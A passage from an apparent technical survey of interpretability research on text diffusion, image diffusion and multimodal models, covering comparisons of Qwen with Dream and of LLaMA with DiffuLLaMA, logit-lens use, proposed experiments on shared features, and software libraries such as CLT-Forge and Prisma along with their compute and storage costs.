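| Who received it | Qwen, Dream | 95.6%, 90.2% | 324 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Who received it | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 97.2%, 87.6% | 162 | 18.2, 19.8 |
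| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 96.2%, 91.8% | 450 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 94.3%, 83.2% | 102 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 23.6%, 47.7% | 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 25.3%, 32.2% | 62 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Missing middle | Qwen, Dream | 63.2%, 75.3% | 367 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Missing middle | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 64.0%, 69.5% | 35 | 13.1, 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves the old mechanism where it still suits the task and reorganises it where the task depends on the whole sequence. The depths support this well, falling by 9 to 12 layers on the last two tasks and by less than 6, or not at all, on the first two. The shared connections support it much less, because Qwen and Dream share more of them on the missing-middle task than on the story task.

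Removing connections gave some causal evidence. On the story task, removing the connections that Qwen and Dream share reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other, randomly chosen connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, disabling the early-layer structures did much more harm than disabling late-layer or random ones.

The Countdown result covers only puzzles that both models solved, about a fifth of the total. Dream solved nearly half, so the comparison leaves out most of its successes, including every puzzle it learned to solve through retraining. Retraining also changed the training data, the objective and the text generation method all at once. Training Qwen further on the same data with its ordinary objective would show whether the data alone moves computation to earlier layers.

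### What changes when the output is text

Several difficulties with image diffusion do not arise in these studies. Kong and colleagues could make controlled pairs by changing visible words while keeping the blanks in the same places, and could score a patch by its effect on the answer's words. The logit lens also works, because retraining kept the original vocabulary. Names made up 13.2% of the top words for Dream's important components and 7.9% for Qwen's, but the readings were less decisive in Dream because a name stood out less from the alternatives.

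A text diffusion model's unfinished output is also easier to read than an image diffusion model's, because halfway through generation it is a sentence with some words missing rather than a noisy latent. Text diffusion is therefore an easier test of interpretability tools than image diffusion.

The difficulties of working in steps remain. Wang and colleagues steered at every step, and Kong and colleagues combined their scores across steps, but neither of these simple approaches traces how a feature at step 5 leads to a particular word at step 20. A year earlier, Sharkey and colleagues had observed that most research explains predictions at a single time step, and that explaining some abilities may require methods that span several. This gap is a better argument for new methods than anything specific to images, because it also exists for text.

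### One network that reads and draws

Some newer models use a single transformer both to understand and to generate images. Lin and colleagues left these out of their survey because there were no mechanistic studies of them. They suggest the logit lens as one method to try. Systems that join a language model to a separate diffusion model, such as GILL, are easier to study because researchers can use language-model methods on one part and diffusion-model methods on the other.

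A network that both recognises and generates images might use the same features to recognise a cat and to draw one. There is reason to expect some overlap. Some of Gemma's features respond to both the word for a planet and its appearance, and researchers can use FLUX's activations to locate objects in photographs, even though FLUX only generates pictures.

To test whether a model uses the same features to recognize and draw cats, a researcher could train one sparse autoencoder on activations from both tasks and find the features active on photographs of cats. If the features are shared, suppressing them while the model draws a cat should remove it from the image. Suppressing equally active features for dogs would show whether the effect is specific to the cat features. A feature could be active in both tasks but matter in only one, so the experiment has to measure the effect on recognition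 and drawing separately.

How well the logit lens works would depend on how the model generates images. If it generates an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, the lens would return a code at each image position, and the researcher would have to decode it into a patch of pixels to interpret it. If the model generates images by denoising, there may be no list to compare with, and the choice of denoising step matters again.

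### What software exists

TransformerLens, a widely used library, lets researchers record and replace activations inside text transformers. Prisma, which Joseph develops, offers similar tools for vision transformers and CLIP. Its longer-term aim is to find circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In early 2025 Lin and colleagues found that other multimodal tools had narrow uses, such as displaying attention in vision-language models or the intermediate steps of a diffusion model. They also found no shared benchmark for multimodal interpretability methods, so two groups studying the same model can't easily tell whose method is more accurate.

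For attribution graphs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released an open library that trains cross-layer transcoders. An ordinary transcoder's features contribute only to the output of their own feed-forward layer, so the same concept can appear as a separate feature in layer after layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to every later layer:

output of layer m = constant + sum, over layers up to m, of (features read at that layer × their weights for layer m)

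This makes graphs smaller, but training takes more compute. A 16-layer model needs 136 sets of output weights instead of 16, and a 34-layer model such as Gemma would need 595. Training on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

Draye and colleagues tested the library on that model and on GPT-2, both of which handle only text. The library collects the text passages that activate each feature and passes the trained transcoder to Circuit-Tracer, another open library, which computes the graph with attention weights frozen. To use Draye and colleagues' library on a prompt-token model, a researcher would have to add a way to store and display image regions. For Gemma, the researcher would also have to add support for two-way attention between image vectors.

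Flamingo-style models need more programming because none of these libraries was designed for gated cross-attention. The software would have to record each new layer's output before and after its gate, apply the mask that limits words to the latest image, and patch the image vectors and the residual stream together. To build graphs, it would also have to trace contributions back through cross-attention into the image encoder. The closed-gate baseline can then be used as a first check of the code. If the language model's weights are unchanged, any difference from the original text model beyond rounding indicates a bug.

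Some trained sparse autoencoders may be reusable. Wang and colleagues shared theirs for text diffusion models on Hugging Face. They found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version tuned to follow instructions, except in the deepest layer. Llama Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders for the text model Llama-3.1-8B. If the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision model contains the same language-model weights, these autoencoders would be a natural starting point for studying it.

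For image diffusion, DifFRACT provides a procedure for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but a different block layout would require changes to how it handles gates and streams. Researchers also have to decide what to store, because the residual streams from one 50-step FLUX picture take up about 27 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The Llama activations that Draye and colleagues trained on would fill about 20 terabytes uncompressed, enough space for only about 740 such pictures. A library for these models therefore has to sample steps and positions as it runs.
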